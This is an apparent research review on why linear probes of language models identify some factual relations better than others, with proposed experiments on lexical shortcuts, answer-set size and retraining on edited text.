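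Mehri and Schütze randomised which label went with which answer and the order of the training examples. In one model they also replaced the animals with words from thirteen other categories. The correlation barely changed, so the choice of animals doesn't explain it. But they did not manipulate linearity. The relations had whatever linear structure pretraining gave them, so the claim that this structure *causes* better generalisation rests on the four controls.

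Those controls leave out co-occurrence, which was the best predictor in Merullo and colleagues' data. The probe and the fine-tuned model also learn to sort the same subjects into the same groups, so anything that makes the groups easy to tell apart, such as typical French surnames, will help both.

The pattern of errors is harder to explain by differences between relations. When a fine-tuned model gives Munich the label for Asia, Mehri and Schütze can check whether the probe also leaned towards Asia for Munich. The wrong answer was among the probe's top three for 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when the wrong answers were shuffled among the subjects of a relation. It was among the original model's own top three for 11.5% of errors, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. Because the shuffling stays within a relation, properties of the whole relation, such as its number of answers, can't produce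 the difference.

However, the study provides little evidence about relations like "mother", because it included only relations with at least five answers that each had at least five subjects. Few mothers in a dataset have five children listed.

### Frequency and salience as one chain

The frequency and salience explanations sound like rivals, but they could be two stages of the same process:

```
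subject and object co-occur in training text --> object is salient in the subject's state --> LRE is faithful
```

The second stage is plausible given other work on subject states. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) predicts from theory that subject states carry each relation's answer as a linearly decodable component, and reports such a signal in five language models, stronger in the middle and late layers than at the input.

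If this chain is right, someone estimating the total effect of frequency on faithfulness shouldn't adjust for salience, because salience is a mediator. But someone estimating the effect of salience should consider adjusting for frequency, which could also affect faithfulness by another route.

Anyone could test the chain with Rohweder and colleagues' published code. If co-occurrence affects faithfulness *only* through salience, its correlation with the lens score should be about 0.46 / 0.74 = 0.62. A much lower figure would mean that co-occurrence also affects faithfulness in some other way, or that one of the measures is poor. A figure near 0.62 would support the chain but not prove it, because a hidden cause of both co-occurrence and salience could produce the same number.

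Notability is one possible confound. People write more about a subject's connection to an object when the subject is famous for it, and a model may find such connections easier to learn for reasons other than repetition. None of these studies measured notability separately from frequency.

Some experimental evidence supports the first stage. *Rewriting History* (2025) retrained model checkpoints after swapping in documents that mention both the subject and the object of chosen facts. Accuracy on those facts rose but stayed below 100%, even though the original model had learned all of them by the next checkpoint, so other documents must have contributed. *LMEnt* (2025) found that models forgot 5.2% of the facts with over 1,000 co-occurrences in a stretch of training, and learned 8% of those with ten or fewer. Both studies measured whether the model knew the fact, so the evidence linking frequency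 to *linearity* remains correlational.

Prompt phrasing is another unmeasured influence. Rohweder and colleagues cite *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) for the finding that linearity varies with how a prompt words the relation, as well as with the model and the layer. If some relations in the dataset have better prompts, adjusting for frequency or *k* won't correct for that.

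These studies are also about decoding objects, whereas Popovič and Färber's probe identifies relations, so neither explanation necessarily applies to it. An analyst could count co-occurrences for the sixteen relations and add the counts to the controls, but with so few relations, this would mostly widen the intervals.

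## Test the lexical explanation by changing the text

The lexical explanation, that the probe depends on recurring words, is the easiest of the seven mechanisms to test by experiment, because changing the words of a sentence takes little effort. Popovič and Färber made a first check by tracing the probe's decisions back to individual words, without changing any text.

### Tracing a decision to words

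Because an attention head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, each probe input x_m splits into parts x_m(j), one for each token *j*. A token's TokenScore adds up its parts, using the same weights as HeadScore:

TokenScore of token *j* = Σ_m (w_m − r_m) × x_m(j)

Suppose the probe has a single input, with a value of 3, and the weight for the chosen relation is 2 higher than the average weight for the others. If "bridge" contributed 2 of the 3, "river" contributed 1.5 and "the" contributed −0.5, their TokenScores are 4, 3 and −1, which add up to the HeadScore of 6.

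In one sentence that the probe correctly labelled "crosses", the high scores fell on "crosses the river" and on "Bridge". The word "bridge" often appears in sentences that state this relation, but doesn't state it by itself. To test how much the probe depends on such words, Popovič and Färber used TF-IDF on the five training sentences per relation to score how typical each token was of each relation. They compared these lexical scores with the TokenScores for the relation the probe had chosen.

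Across the four models, the average rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.095 to 0.115. Tokens with a positive lexical score supplied 47.5% to 49.1% of the positive evidence. (In the example above, if only "bridge" were typical of the relation, this share would be 4/7, or 57%.) The researchers called an error strongly aligned with typical words if the correlation was at least 0.30 and the share at least 50%. Between 5.3% and 7.7% of errors met both conditions. From these figures, they concluded that typical words are probably not the main cause.

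### What the attribution figures leave open

The low correlation and the large share are compatible because a rank correlation weights every token equally, while the share can depend on one or two tokens with large scores. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens, and only "bridge" and "river" are typical of the chosen relation, both to the same degree. "Bridge" has the highest TokenScore and supplies 49% of the positive evidence, while "river" ranks 17th and supplies none. The correlation is only 0.09, even though the decision may depend on "bridge".

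A share of 49% doesn't prove a shortcut either. Popovič and Färber don't report what share of all tokens had a positive lexical score. If about half did, evidence spread at random would give the same figure. If only a tenth did, 49% would be almost five times what chance predicts. The lexical scores also don't distinguish words that state the relation, such as "crosses", from words that merely accompany it.

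The share of errors counted as aligned depends heavily on the cut-off for the correlation. As a rough guide, suppose the correlations for LLaMA-3.1 8B's errors are normally distributed around 0.095, and half of the errors meet the 50% condition regardless of their correlation. To match the published 5.3%, the standard deviation must be about 0.16. Lowering the cut-off from 0.30 to 0.20 would then raise the share to 13%, and a cut-off of 0.10 would raise it to 24%.

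The count also covers only errors, whereas the lexical explanation is mainly about correct predictions. If the word "star" helps the probe label "constellation" sentences correctly, it raises precision without adding any errors to the count. The correlation and the share include correct predictions, but both are averages over all sixteen relations, so they could hide a strong dependence in a few.

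Even a perfect attribution would describe only the probe's decision on the original text. Earlier layers may have added information from "bridge" to the hidden state of "river" before a head reads it, so some of the evidence credited to "river" may come from "bridge". Removing "bridge" would also change the attention weights on the remaining words. And if either word alone is enough for the decision, both can have high TokenScores even though removing just one would not change the decision. TokenScore is a good way to choose which words to change, but the model has to be run on the new text to find out what effect the change has.

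### Give a text classifier the same sentences

The simplest experiment is to train a classifier on word counts or n-grams (sequences of *n* neighbouring words), without the language model. It uses the same five training sentences per relation, the same hidden names and the same test sentences as the probe. If the lexical explanation is right, this classifier should do well and badly on the same relations as the probe. It would count against the explanation if the classifier did little better than guessing, or if it did as well on "mother" as on "constellation". Popovič and Färber report no such baseline.

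If the text classifier is as accurate as the probe, words are sufficient for the task, but the probe may still have used something else. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined probes that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were consistently more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets they were trained on. A naive Bayes classifier that only counted n-grams was 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. These results alone can't show whether the probes had learned to recognise harm or the same surface patterns as the n-gram classifier.

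A probe that beats the text classifier may still depend on vocabulary. A classifier that counts words can't use "viaduct" as a cue if its five training sentences contain only "bridge". A language model probably represents the two words similarly, so a probe trained on the same sentences can respond to both. A fairer comparison would include a baseline that uses sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model that summarise a whole sentence.

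In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of baseline. Their probes predicted three things about a user's request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world, such as a booking. The probes for Llama 3.1 8B got all three right for 94.0% of ordinary requests, compared with 83.3% to 86.0% for the text baselines. Since a classifier without access to the model could achieve most of the probes' score, a harder test was needed to show what the rest depended on.

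### Give the probe arbitrary labels

A control task measures how well a probe can do by recognising words alone. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. "Dog", for example, might be labelled a verb in every sentence. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising which word has which label. On the real parts of speech, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate and a more complex one 97.3%. On the random labels, they were 71.2% and 92.8% accurate. Selectivity, the difference between a probe's two accuracies, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the more complex one.

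Selectivity can also reverse a ranking based on accuracy. With the linear probe, the first layer of the language model ELMo gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may have looked better only because it made individual words easier to identify. Comparing selectivity across relations would show whether "constellation" still scores higher than "mother" after we subtract the accuracy the probe can achieve from word identity.

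Testing the lexical explanation requires a control built around the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for a different confound, position in the text. Its probes predicted whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from early in the text, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gave every state at a position the same random label. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so that only position remained informative. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, so they had learned something besides position.

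For relations, one could group sentences by a telltale word, such as "son", and shuffle the labels within each group. If a probe trained on the real labels did no better than one trained on the shuffled labels, that would support the lexical explanation. If it did clearly better, that would count against the explanation, because the probe would be separating relations among sentences that share the word. The test needs more than five training sentences per relation, since a probe can't memorise labels for words it has never seen. FewRel has 700 per relation, which should be enough for common words.

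A high score on a control task doesn't always mean that the probe itself memorised the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model by prompting it, and the method was 74.48% accurate at predicting random part-of-speech labels. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a model's representations contain nothing that helps with random labels. Each label depends on which word is present, so the labels are easier to learn from a representation that clearly identifies the word.

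Removing the test items that memorisation could solve avoids this problem. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) did this for 17 datasets in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*. In 11 of them, accuracy fell more for models with random weights than for pretrained ones, so the original tests had understated what pretraining added. The share of memorisable items ranged from 98% in one part-of-speech dataset to 3% in a relation dataset. Exact repetition may therefore be a minor problem for relation probes, but this filter doesn't remove looser cues, such as a shared topic.

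### Train on some wordings and test on others

Popovič and Färber draw the training and test sentences for a relation from the same pool, so a cue that works in one set will usually work in the other. A harder test would use different wording in each set. For "mother", the probe could be trained on sentences that call someone a son or daughter and tested on sentences that say who gave birth to whom. If precision stayed the same, the words that differ between the sets could not explain the probe's success.

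A fall in precision is harder to interpret, because the new sentences may be more difficult. The researcher should train a second probe on the new wordings. If the second probe does well on them and the first doesn't, the sentences carry a usable signal, and the first probe had learned something specific to its training set.

The harmful-prompt probes failed a test of this type. One probe for Llama-3.1 8B was 99.5% accurate on prompts from its own datasets, but it detected only 29.0% and 41.7% of the prompts in two unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts. When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether each prompt was harmful, the models were 96.5% to 100% accurate, so the probes' failure wasn't due to a lack of knowledge in the models.

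Li and Kim (2026) got a different outcome in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*. They trained probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in 25 models, using 40 datasets that each focus on one type of contrast, such as "these dogs like to jump" against "these dogs likes to jump". They tested each probe on all 40 datasets and called it successful if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. For probes applied at the end of the sentence, excluding tests within the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the success rate by only 2.2 points on average.

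Accuracy was still somewhat higher when the training and test sentences were similar. Li and Kim measured similarity in sentence length, shared words and the model's representations, and used regression to remove the contribution of all three. The remaining accuracy was well above that of the probes with shuffled labels. This adjustment has the weakness Westfall and Yarkoni described, because three rough measures can't capture every resemblance between sentences.

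Li and Kim tested another confound by selecting the training data instead of using a regression. Grammatical sentences are usually more probable than ungrammatical ones, so a probe might detect probability instead of grammar. They reversed this link by training on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. The largest drop in any model's average accuracy was 3.19 points. A probe that had learned only probability should have done much worse.

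Even in the five models with the strongest signals, successful probes for English averaged only about 67% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. These results are good evidence that the models represent something more general than the wording of one dataset, but not that a linear probe can read it reliably.

### Change the relation or the words, but not both

The most direct test uses pairs of texts that separate the words from the relation, for example by keeping the words the same and changing the relation. In "Elena is the mother of Marko", the correct label is "child" if the prompt hides "Marko" and "mother" if it hides "Elena". A classifier that counts words and ignores names and word order must give both versions the same label, so it can never get both right. If a probe usually got both right, that would be strong evidence against an explanation based on word counts. Half of the pairs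 should use the opposite order, as in "Marko's mother is Elena", so that the probe can't use the position of the hidden name as a cue.

For "constellation", the researcher could add "discoverer" as a seventeenth relation, with sentences about who discovered stars in a constellation. If the probe labelled these sentences "constellation", it would probably be responding to the topic. If it distinguished the two relations, that would count against the lexical explanation.

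The other type of pair keeps the relation and changes the words, like the rewording of "constellation" sentences proposed earlier. Unchanged precision would count against the lexical explanation. If a language model rewords the sentences, it should do so for every relation. Otherwise, its style could become a new cue for the relations whose sentences it reworded.

Wang and colleagues used both types of change. First, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The correct label for these cleaned prompts was "harmless". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts, which changed the structure but not the harmless meaning. With Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, as the harmless training data, the accuracy of the probes was:

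| Model and source of harmful prompts | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3 4B, AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The probes classified most of the cleaned prompts as harmful, although these no longer contained the harmful words. The main cue in this test was therefore the form of the request, which a list of typical words could easily miss. Vocabulary also mattered, since the probes classified 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, as harmful.

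Choo and colleagues wrote 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong answer. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests a need to look up live data, but the answer is in the request. The probes for Llama 3.1 8B did better than the text baselines on the property that each request was designed to disguise:

| Property | Requests | Best text baseline | Probe |
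|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Needs outside information | 77 | 64.9% | 72.7% |
| Needs processing | 70 | 55.7% | 67.1% |
| Changes something in the world | 73 | 79.5% | 97.3% |
| All requests | 220 | 62.3% | 79.1% |

A rough 95% interval for the overall lead of 16.8 points runs from 8 to 25 points. The calculation treats the two methods' errors as independent, which probably makes its intervals too wide. Applied to each property separately, it gives an interval that excludes zero only for changes in the world. That property is also the most closely tied to words, because the labelling rule depends on the explicit verbs in the request. "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user plans to book one. The probe may therefore have done better partly by identifying the relevant verb, which would mean it still relied on the wording.

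Misleading wording also made the probes much less accurate. They got all three properties right for 94.0% of requests on the ordinary test, but for only 60.5% on this one. The text baselines fell further, to between 35.9% and 38.6%.

### Hide the names

Names can give away a relation even when the rest of the sentence doesn't. If only one of the sixteen relations has stars as subjects, a star's name is enough to identify "constellation". Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Context or Names*, measured how much names contribute by training classifiers on different parts of the input. Their dataset had 42 relations. The F1 scores for a classifier based on BERT were:

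| Input | F1 |
|---|---:|
| Full sentence | 0.683 |
| Names replaced by their types, such as "person" | 0.686 |
| Names hidden | 0.570 |
| Names only | 0.466 |
| Types only | 0.277 |

Replacing names with types did not reduce the classifier's performance, so most of the useful information in the names was about the kind of thing they referred to. But the classifier did much better with names alone than with types alone, which suggests that it could also exploit associations with particular names. *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* (2020) found that names alone sometimes gave better results than the text with its names hidden.

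Popovič and Färber's probe receives the subject's name but not the object's. A researcher could replace the subject with an invented name of the same type, and then with a neutral placeholder. If precision for "constellation" stayed the same with both, names could not explain why it is higher than for other relations. If precision fell only with the placeholder, the probe would be using the subject's type. If it fell with the invented name, the probe would be using knowledge of the particular star.

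The replacement has to cover every name for the subject. In one of Popovič and Färber's sentences, the annotated subject is "World Serpent", but the TokenScores point to "Jörmungandr", another name for the same creature. Replacing only "World Serpent" would leave "Jörmungandr" in the text.

Hiding names also removes legitimate information, so a fall in precision isn't always evidence of a shortcut. Peng and colleagues examined a sample of the errors that appeared only after they hid the names. In 31% of them, even a person would have struggled to tell which relation the sentence expressed, and in another 27% the sentence had become ambiguous. In the remaining 42%, the text still expressed the relation clearly, so the classifier had probably been depending on the names.

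### Reword the question

Researchers can also vary the instructions in a prompt. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* tested whether a linear probe could predict a model's answer to a question about a sentence from its hidden state for the sentence alone. For the question of whether the sentence is true, the paper varied the task description and the permitted answers (true or false, valid or invalid, yes or no). The probe's F1 score stayed at 0.93 or 0.94 in the middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B. In Gemma-2 2B, it stayed between 0.90 and 0.92 in the middle layer but varied considerably in earlier layers.

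The paper translated the instructions for identifying a sentence's language. In the middle layer of Gemma-2, the score was 0.62 with English instructions and 0.51 with Italian or Spanish ones.

Sensitivity to the question's wording is a separate issue from the lexical explanation, because the paper did not change the sentences. Popovič and Färber used the same basic fill-in-the-blanks instructions for every relation, so differences in the question can't explain why "constellation" has higher precision than "mother". But a different prompt might change the size of the gap.

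### Why the outcomes differ

The choice of language model can't explain the contrast between these studies, because Llama-3.1 8B appears in all four and is the main model in Popovič and Färber's analysis. The training data are a more likely reason. Wang and colleagues took their harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets, so a prompt's style predicted its label almost as well as its meaning did.

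The other two probing studies of meaning and grammar made such shortcuts less useful. For half of their training data, Choo and colleagues wrote requests for all eight combinations of the three properties within the same scenario, so the topic of a request was little help in predicting its labels. Li and Kim used grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that were nearly identical.

The choice of test also matters. The harmful-prompt probes and the request-property probes both scored very well on ordinary test data, and they differed only when wording and meaning pointed to opposite answers. On such a test, a probe for a yes-or-no label that scores below 50% follows the wording more often than the meaning. For Llama-3.1 8B, the harmful-prompt probe scored about 21%, and the request-property probes scored 79%.

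Popovič and Färber's data may have a similar confound to the harmful prompts. FewRel's sentences about constellations probably share a topic that none of the other fifteen relations has, so a probe could learn the topic instead of the relation. This shortcut is much less useful for "mother", "child" and "spouse", because their sentences share a topic with each other. Recurring words could therefore explain much of the gap between "constellation" and "mother", even if they account for few of the probe's errors.

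The size of that part is measurable. Suppose removing the telltale words from the "constellation" test sentences lowered precision on LLaMA-3.1 8B from 98.8% to about 71%, halfway to the figure for "mother", without making the relation less clear. Those words would then account for half the gap.

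## Vary answer-set size and connectedness independently

Rewording sentences can show how much the probe depends on vocabulary, but it leaves answer-set size and connectedness correlated. An experiment could separate them by varying each independently within one relation, which would also fill the two empty cells (large answer sets with single links, and small ones with double links). The design below is a proposal, and all its results are hypothetical.

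### An experiment inside "place of birth"

Although "place of birth" isn't one of the sixteen relations, it suits this purpose because it means the same thing for everyone. A difference between two groups of people therefore can't come from one group having a more generic relation.

Immanuel Kant was born and died in Königsberg, so two links connect him to the city. E. T. A. Hoffmann was born there but died in Berlin, so he has only the birth link. The researcher hides the city in "Kant was a native of Königsberg" and "Hoffmann was a native of Königsberg", and checks whether the probe labels both sentences "place of birth". The sentences have the same correct label and differ only in the person's name, and neither mentions a death.

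The researcher did not assign places of death at random, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Someone who died in their birth city probably appears alongside its name more often in the training text. That could make the relation easier to recognise and hide any harm from the second relation, so the researcher should match the groups on co-occurrence. Some pairs have further relations (Kant also taught in Königsberg), and the researcher has to find and exclude those pairs. A second relation can interfere only if the model has learned it, so it makes sense to ask the model where each person was born and died, and to keep only the people for whom it gets both right. This filter must apply to both groups, or it will create another difference between them.

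To vary answer-set size, the experimenter draws each sentence's city from a pool of either 10 or 1,000. The ten should be chosen at random from the thousand, because choosing the ten largest would change how famous the cities are as well as how many there are. The other relations in the test must use different cities, because recognising an object helps a probe only if the object indicates a single relation, as Orion presumably does in the original data.

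The third factor is lexical variety:

```
links between person and city:   1 or 2
cities in the pool:              10 or 1,000
sentence forms:                  2 or 40
```

Crossing the three factors gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. The pool and the sentence forms apply to both training and test sentences, so they require four kinds of probe, one for each combination. Each probe trains on six "place of birth" sentences, three about one-link people and three about two-link people, and then labels sentences about both groups, so a quirk of one probe affects both.

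The experiment should measure recall instead of precision, because some errors that lower precision don't belong to any group. For example, if the probe wrongly labels a sentence about a film "place of birth", precision falls, but the sentence is in neither the one-link nor the two-link group. If recall is 99% in every cell, the sentences are too easy to reveal any factor's effect, so a pilot should adjust the wording until recall is around 80% in the easiest cells.

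The researcher then reruns the design without the labels that compete most closely with "place of birth", such as "place of death" and "residence". Unrelated relations should replace them to keep the number of labels the same, since Popovič and Färber's probe did better when it had fewer labels to choose from. Another rerun uses yes-or-no probes. Both reruns can reuse the stored activations for "place of birth", so they need little extra compute.

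### How many sentences each cell needs

Suppose recall is 80% for one-link people and 70% for two-link people. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, each cell needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 290

test sentences. The 1.96 keeps the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. The second bracket adds up the variances of a right-or-wrong outcome at each level of recall. Smaller effects are much more expensive. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take about 1,090 sentences per cell.

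Eight cells of 290 sentences make 2,320 in total. To test one factor, the researcher averages over the other two and compares 1,160 sentences with the other 1,160, which is enough to detect a difference of about 5 points. An interaction, such as a second link doing more harm when the wording varies, would be a difference between two differences, and it has to be about 10 points to be detected with the same power.

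The formula assumes independent outcomes, and with only ten cities that assumption fails. If one city is easy to recognise, all of its sentences benefit. The usual correction divides the number of sentences by

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of sentences per city and the ICC (intraclass correlation) is the share of the variance that lies between cities. With an ICC of 0.05, ten cities can never be worth more than 10 / 0.05 = 200 independent sentences, however many the researcher adds. Three separate sets of ten cities, with 20 sentences per city, would be worth 600 / 1.95, or about 308.

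Matching reduces the number of pairs needed. Kant and Hoffmann share a city and a sentence form, so their outcomes will tend to agree. If matched outcomes correlate at 0.3, comparing one link with two takes about 204 pairs instead of 290.

### Why one relation isn't enough

Thousands of sentences about birthplaces still test only one relation. A second link might do unusual harm here because birth and death are both events that tie a person to a place. Other relations allow similar comparisons, since some films were written by their director, some companies still have their founder as chief executive, and some books were illustrated by their author.

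Suppose a second link lowers recall by 10 points on average, and this effect varies between relations with a standard deviation of 8 points. With 290 sentences per cell, each measured effect also has a sampling error of about 3.6 points, so the measured effects would have a standard deviation of √(8² + 3.6²), or 8.8. The researcher would need about eight relations for 80% power. Unlimited sentences per cell would reduce that only to about seven.

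### Reading three possible results

The table gives percent recall, averaged over the two levels of lexical variety, for three results the experiment could produce. "Rivals removed" refers to the rerun without "place of death" and "residence".

| Result | Labels | 1 link, 10 cities | 1 link, 1,000 cities | 2 links, 10 cities | 2 links, 1,000 cities |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A second link hurts | All | 80 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
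| | Rivals removed | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| A small pool helps | All | 80 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| | Rivals removed | 84 | 74 | 84 | 74 |
| Only the labels matter | All | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| | Rivals removed | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

If a second link lowers accuracy and removing the rival labels closes the gap, the likely mechanism is coexisting relations. The model represents both that Kant was born in Königsberg and that he died there, and the extra signal supports the wrong label. In that case, most of the additional errors should be "place of death", and yes-or-no probes should show little or no gap. Overlapping directions alone wouldn't produce this result, because the directions for birth and death overlap just as much when the sentence is about Hoffmann.

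If a small pool helps, the probe is probably recognising cities from training. The researcher can check this by sorting the test sentences by whether their city appeared in training. Six training sentences with different cities cover 60% of a pool of ten, but only 0.6% of a pool of 1,000. If recognition explains an average gain of 10 points in the pool of ten, the gain should be about 17 points for cities seen in training and zero for the others. An equal gain for unseen cities would suggest that the ten cities happened to be easy.

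If only the labels matter, either confusable labels or overlapping directions could explain the result, since removing "place of death" from the test also removes a competing direction. A classifier that sees only the text would help distinguish these explanations. If it also improved by about 20 points when the competing labels were removed, the geometry of the language model wouldn't be needed to explain the result.

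This result would also mean that neither connectedness nor the number of cities in the sentences had a sizeable effect for this relation. The explanations based on weak recognition, recurring words and pretraining frequency all predict this, because the comparisons hold meaning, wording and frequency roughly constant. Any fall in recall as the number of sentence forms rises from 2 to 40 would separately measure how much recurring words contribute.

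On LLaMA-3.1 8B, recall for "constellation" is 50 points higher than for "mother". A second link that lowers recall by 10 points would explain a fifth of that gap, even if the full effect for birthplaces also applied to mothers.

### What resampling can't change

The language model is the same in all eight cells. It learned "place of birth" from text that mentioned a huge number of cities, and restricting the probe's sentences to ten cities doesn't change that. Perhaps a model represents a relation more clearly if the relation had few answers in the model's own training data. This would be an eighth mechanism, and resampling can't test it. A flat result would count against the idea that the probe recognises cities, but "constellation" might still be easy because the model had only 88 to learn.

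Connectedness has a different problem. Kant and Hoffmann already had different links to Königsberg in the training text, and the researcher selected them rather than changing those links. Matching can remove only the differences that someone thought to measure, so others may remain.

Researchers can set the answer-set size or connectedness that a model learns only by controlling its training text. In an invented world, they can toss a coin to decide whether each person dies in their birth city, so that any other differences between the two groups are due to chance. They can also choose at random which invented relation has 10 possible answers and which has 1,000.

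Even then, some quantities remain linked by arithmetic:

number of subjects = number of answers × subjects per answer

Dividing 5,000 invented people evenly among ten cities puts 500 in each, while dividing them among 1,000 cities puts five in each. Keeping five people per city would leave only 50 people in the ten-city condition. The researcher can run three conditions: 1,000 cities with 5,000 people, ten cities with 5,000 people, and ten cities with 50 people. If both ten-city conditions differ from the 1,000-city condition in the same direction, the number of answers is the simplest explanation.

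Training a model from scratch on only invented facts gives the most control, but usually in very small models. Continued pretraining mixes documents about the invented facts into ordinary text partway through training. The model is then more realistic, but it already represents birthplaces and may fit the new facts into that structure. Fine-tuning requires less compute but has the same weakness. Mehri and Schütze's fine-tuned models did best on relations that were already linear, so a probe might mostly measure what the model had before. Researchers can also remove real documents and retrain, which avoids invented facts but makes it hard to change one property at a time.

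### Defining the effect of training data on a probe

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, define what such a retraining experiment measures. Let acc(A, B) be the probe's accuracy when the language model learns from text about world A, while the probe's own training and test labels come from world B. The part of the score that is due to the model having learned from world M instead of world M′ is

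effect = acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

The second term requires another language model. To avoid training one, Jin and Rinard compute acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′), which requires only another probe. They call M′ a valid baseline if it meets two conditions:

acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M)

acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M)

Under the second condition, the shortcut subtracts at least as much as the full calculation, so if the shortcut gives a positive number, the true effect is at least that large. The first condition guarantees the same with the two worlds swapped.

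The experiment used a 350-million-parameter transformer trained on a million programs for steering a robot around an 8 × 8 grid. The training text gave the robot's surroundings at the start and end of each program. For the steps in between, the probe had to recover the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock. In the baseline world, the commands for moving and turning swapped meanings. That world should be exactly as easy for a language model to learn, so both conditions hold.

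The raw scores were misleading. The most complex probe was about 51% accurate on states after 6 to 10 commands, which the training text had included as end states, and about 58% accurate on states after fewer or more commands. Subtracting the baseline reversed the order and left about 15 points for the first group and 7 for the second. The choice of baseline also matters. When Jin and Rinard exchanged only left and right turns, the difference was close to zero, because the robot's path was usually a mirror image and the labels hardly changed.

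This shortcut is unlikely to work for answer-set size. Swapping two commands leaves the language equally difficult, but no such swap turns a world with ten cities into one with 1,000. Symmetry therefore can't guarantee the two conditions, so the researcher has to retrain.

### Retraining on edited text

*Rewriting History* recounts that in 2023 Kandpal and colleagues took a subset of factual questions, removed every document in which the relevant terms occurred together, and trained a new model from scratch. The removed documents made up 30% of the training data. Deleting that much text also changes how common other words are and which topics the data covers, so it can't isolate a single property.

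*Rewriting History* made smaller edits to the training of OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It chose facts that a model had just learned, went back to the previous checkpoint, and replaced documents in the next 150 to 500 training steps. Replacing documents that mentioned both a fact's subject and its object (0.5% to 4.7% of documents) lowered accuracy on these facts, but it was still 30.7 to 66.5 points higher than a baseline that always gives the relation's most common object. Replacing every document that mentioned *either* one prevented the learning entirely, but changed 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

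Deleting the obvious documents to remove a link may leave much of the knowledge in place, so the researcher has to test the model afterwards on where Kant died. A document that mentions both Kant and Königsberg may be about his birth, his death or both, so deleting it could remove the link that the experiment is supposed to keep. The edits therefore have to target individual statements.

Retraining is also noisy. Runs with the same starting point and the same text in the same order gave different results, which *Rewriting History* attributes to the way training is spread across several processors. On its multiple-choice tests, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.6 to 6.5 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points, an experiment would need about five runs per condition to have 80% power to detect a 10-point difference.

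*LMEnt* (2025) makes it much easier to find the statements to edit. It consists of 12 models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, along with an index of where each entity occurs in the text and at which training step. The index includes mentions that use a pronoun or description instead of a name, and it distinguishes the city of Buffalo from the football team. At least 97% of the passages it retrieved were about the right entity, even in long lists of results, while the share fell to 27% for one text search that included alternative names.

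The corpus has only 3.6 billion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, one pass with the largest model takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 15 hours on one H100 processor at 40% of its peak speed. Five runs per condition are therefore feasible. The experiment would have to use well-documented facts. After up to six passes, the *LMEnt* models reached only 7.4% accuracy on PopQA, a question set mostly about obscure entities. On questions whose subject and answer often occur together, they reached 66%, the same as the much more heavily trained OLMo-1B. *LMEnt* reports observational analyses and leaves causal edits to future work.

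Cost is a bigger obstacle for larger models. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) proposes running several independent pretraining experiments inside a single training run, and gives a way to test beforehand whether they depend on each other. Dozens of invented relations, with different answer-set sizes and different shares of double links, could share one run. This would suit answer-set size especially well because the relation is the unit of analysis. But the approach works only if the experiments don't interfere, and the superposition explanation predicts that relations will interfere with each other, so the dependence test would be essential.

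### Small models trained on invented facts

Two studies of small models come close to the missing experiment, but neither trains a probe to name relations. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (May 2026) trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with 2 to 16 relations. Each relation randomly matched every subject with a different answer, so every answer set had 4,096 members.

The study compared training the embeddings, the vectors that represent the names, with freezing them at their random starting values. When they were frozen, the rest of the model had to store the facts. With 16 relations, the model needed vectors of at least 128 numbers to memorise all the facts when the embeddings were trainable, and at least 512 when they were frozen.

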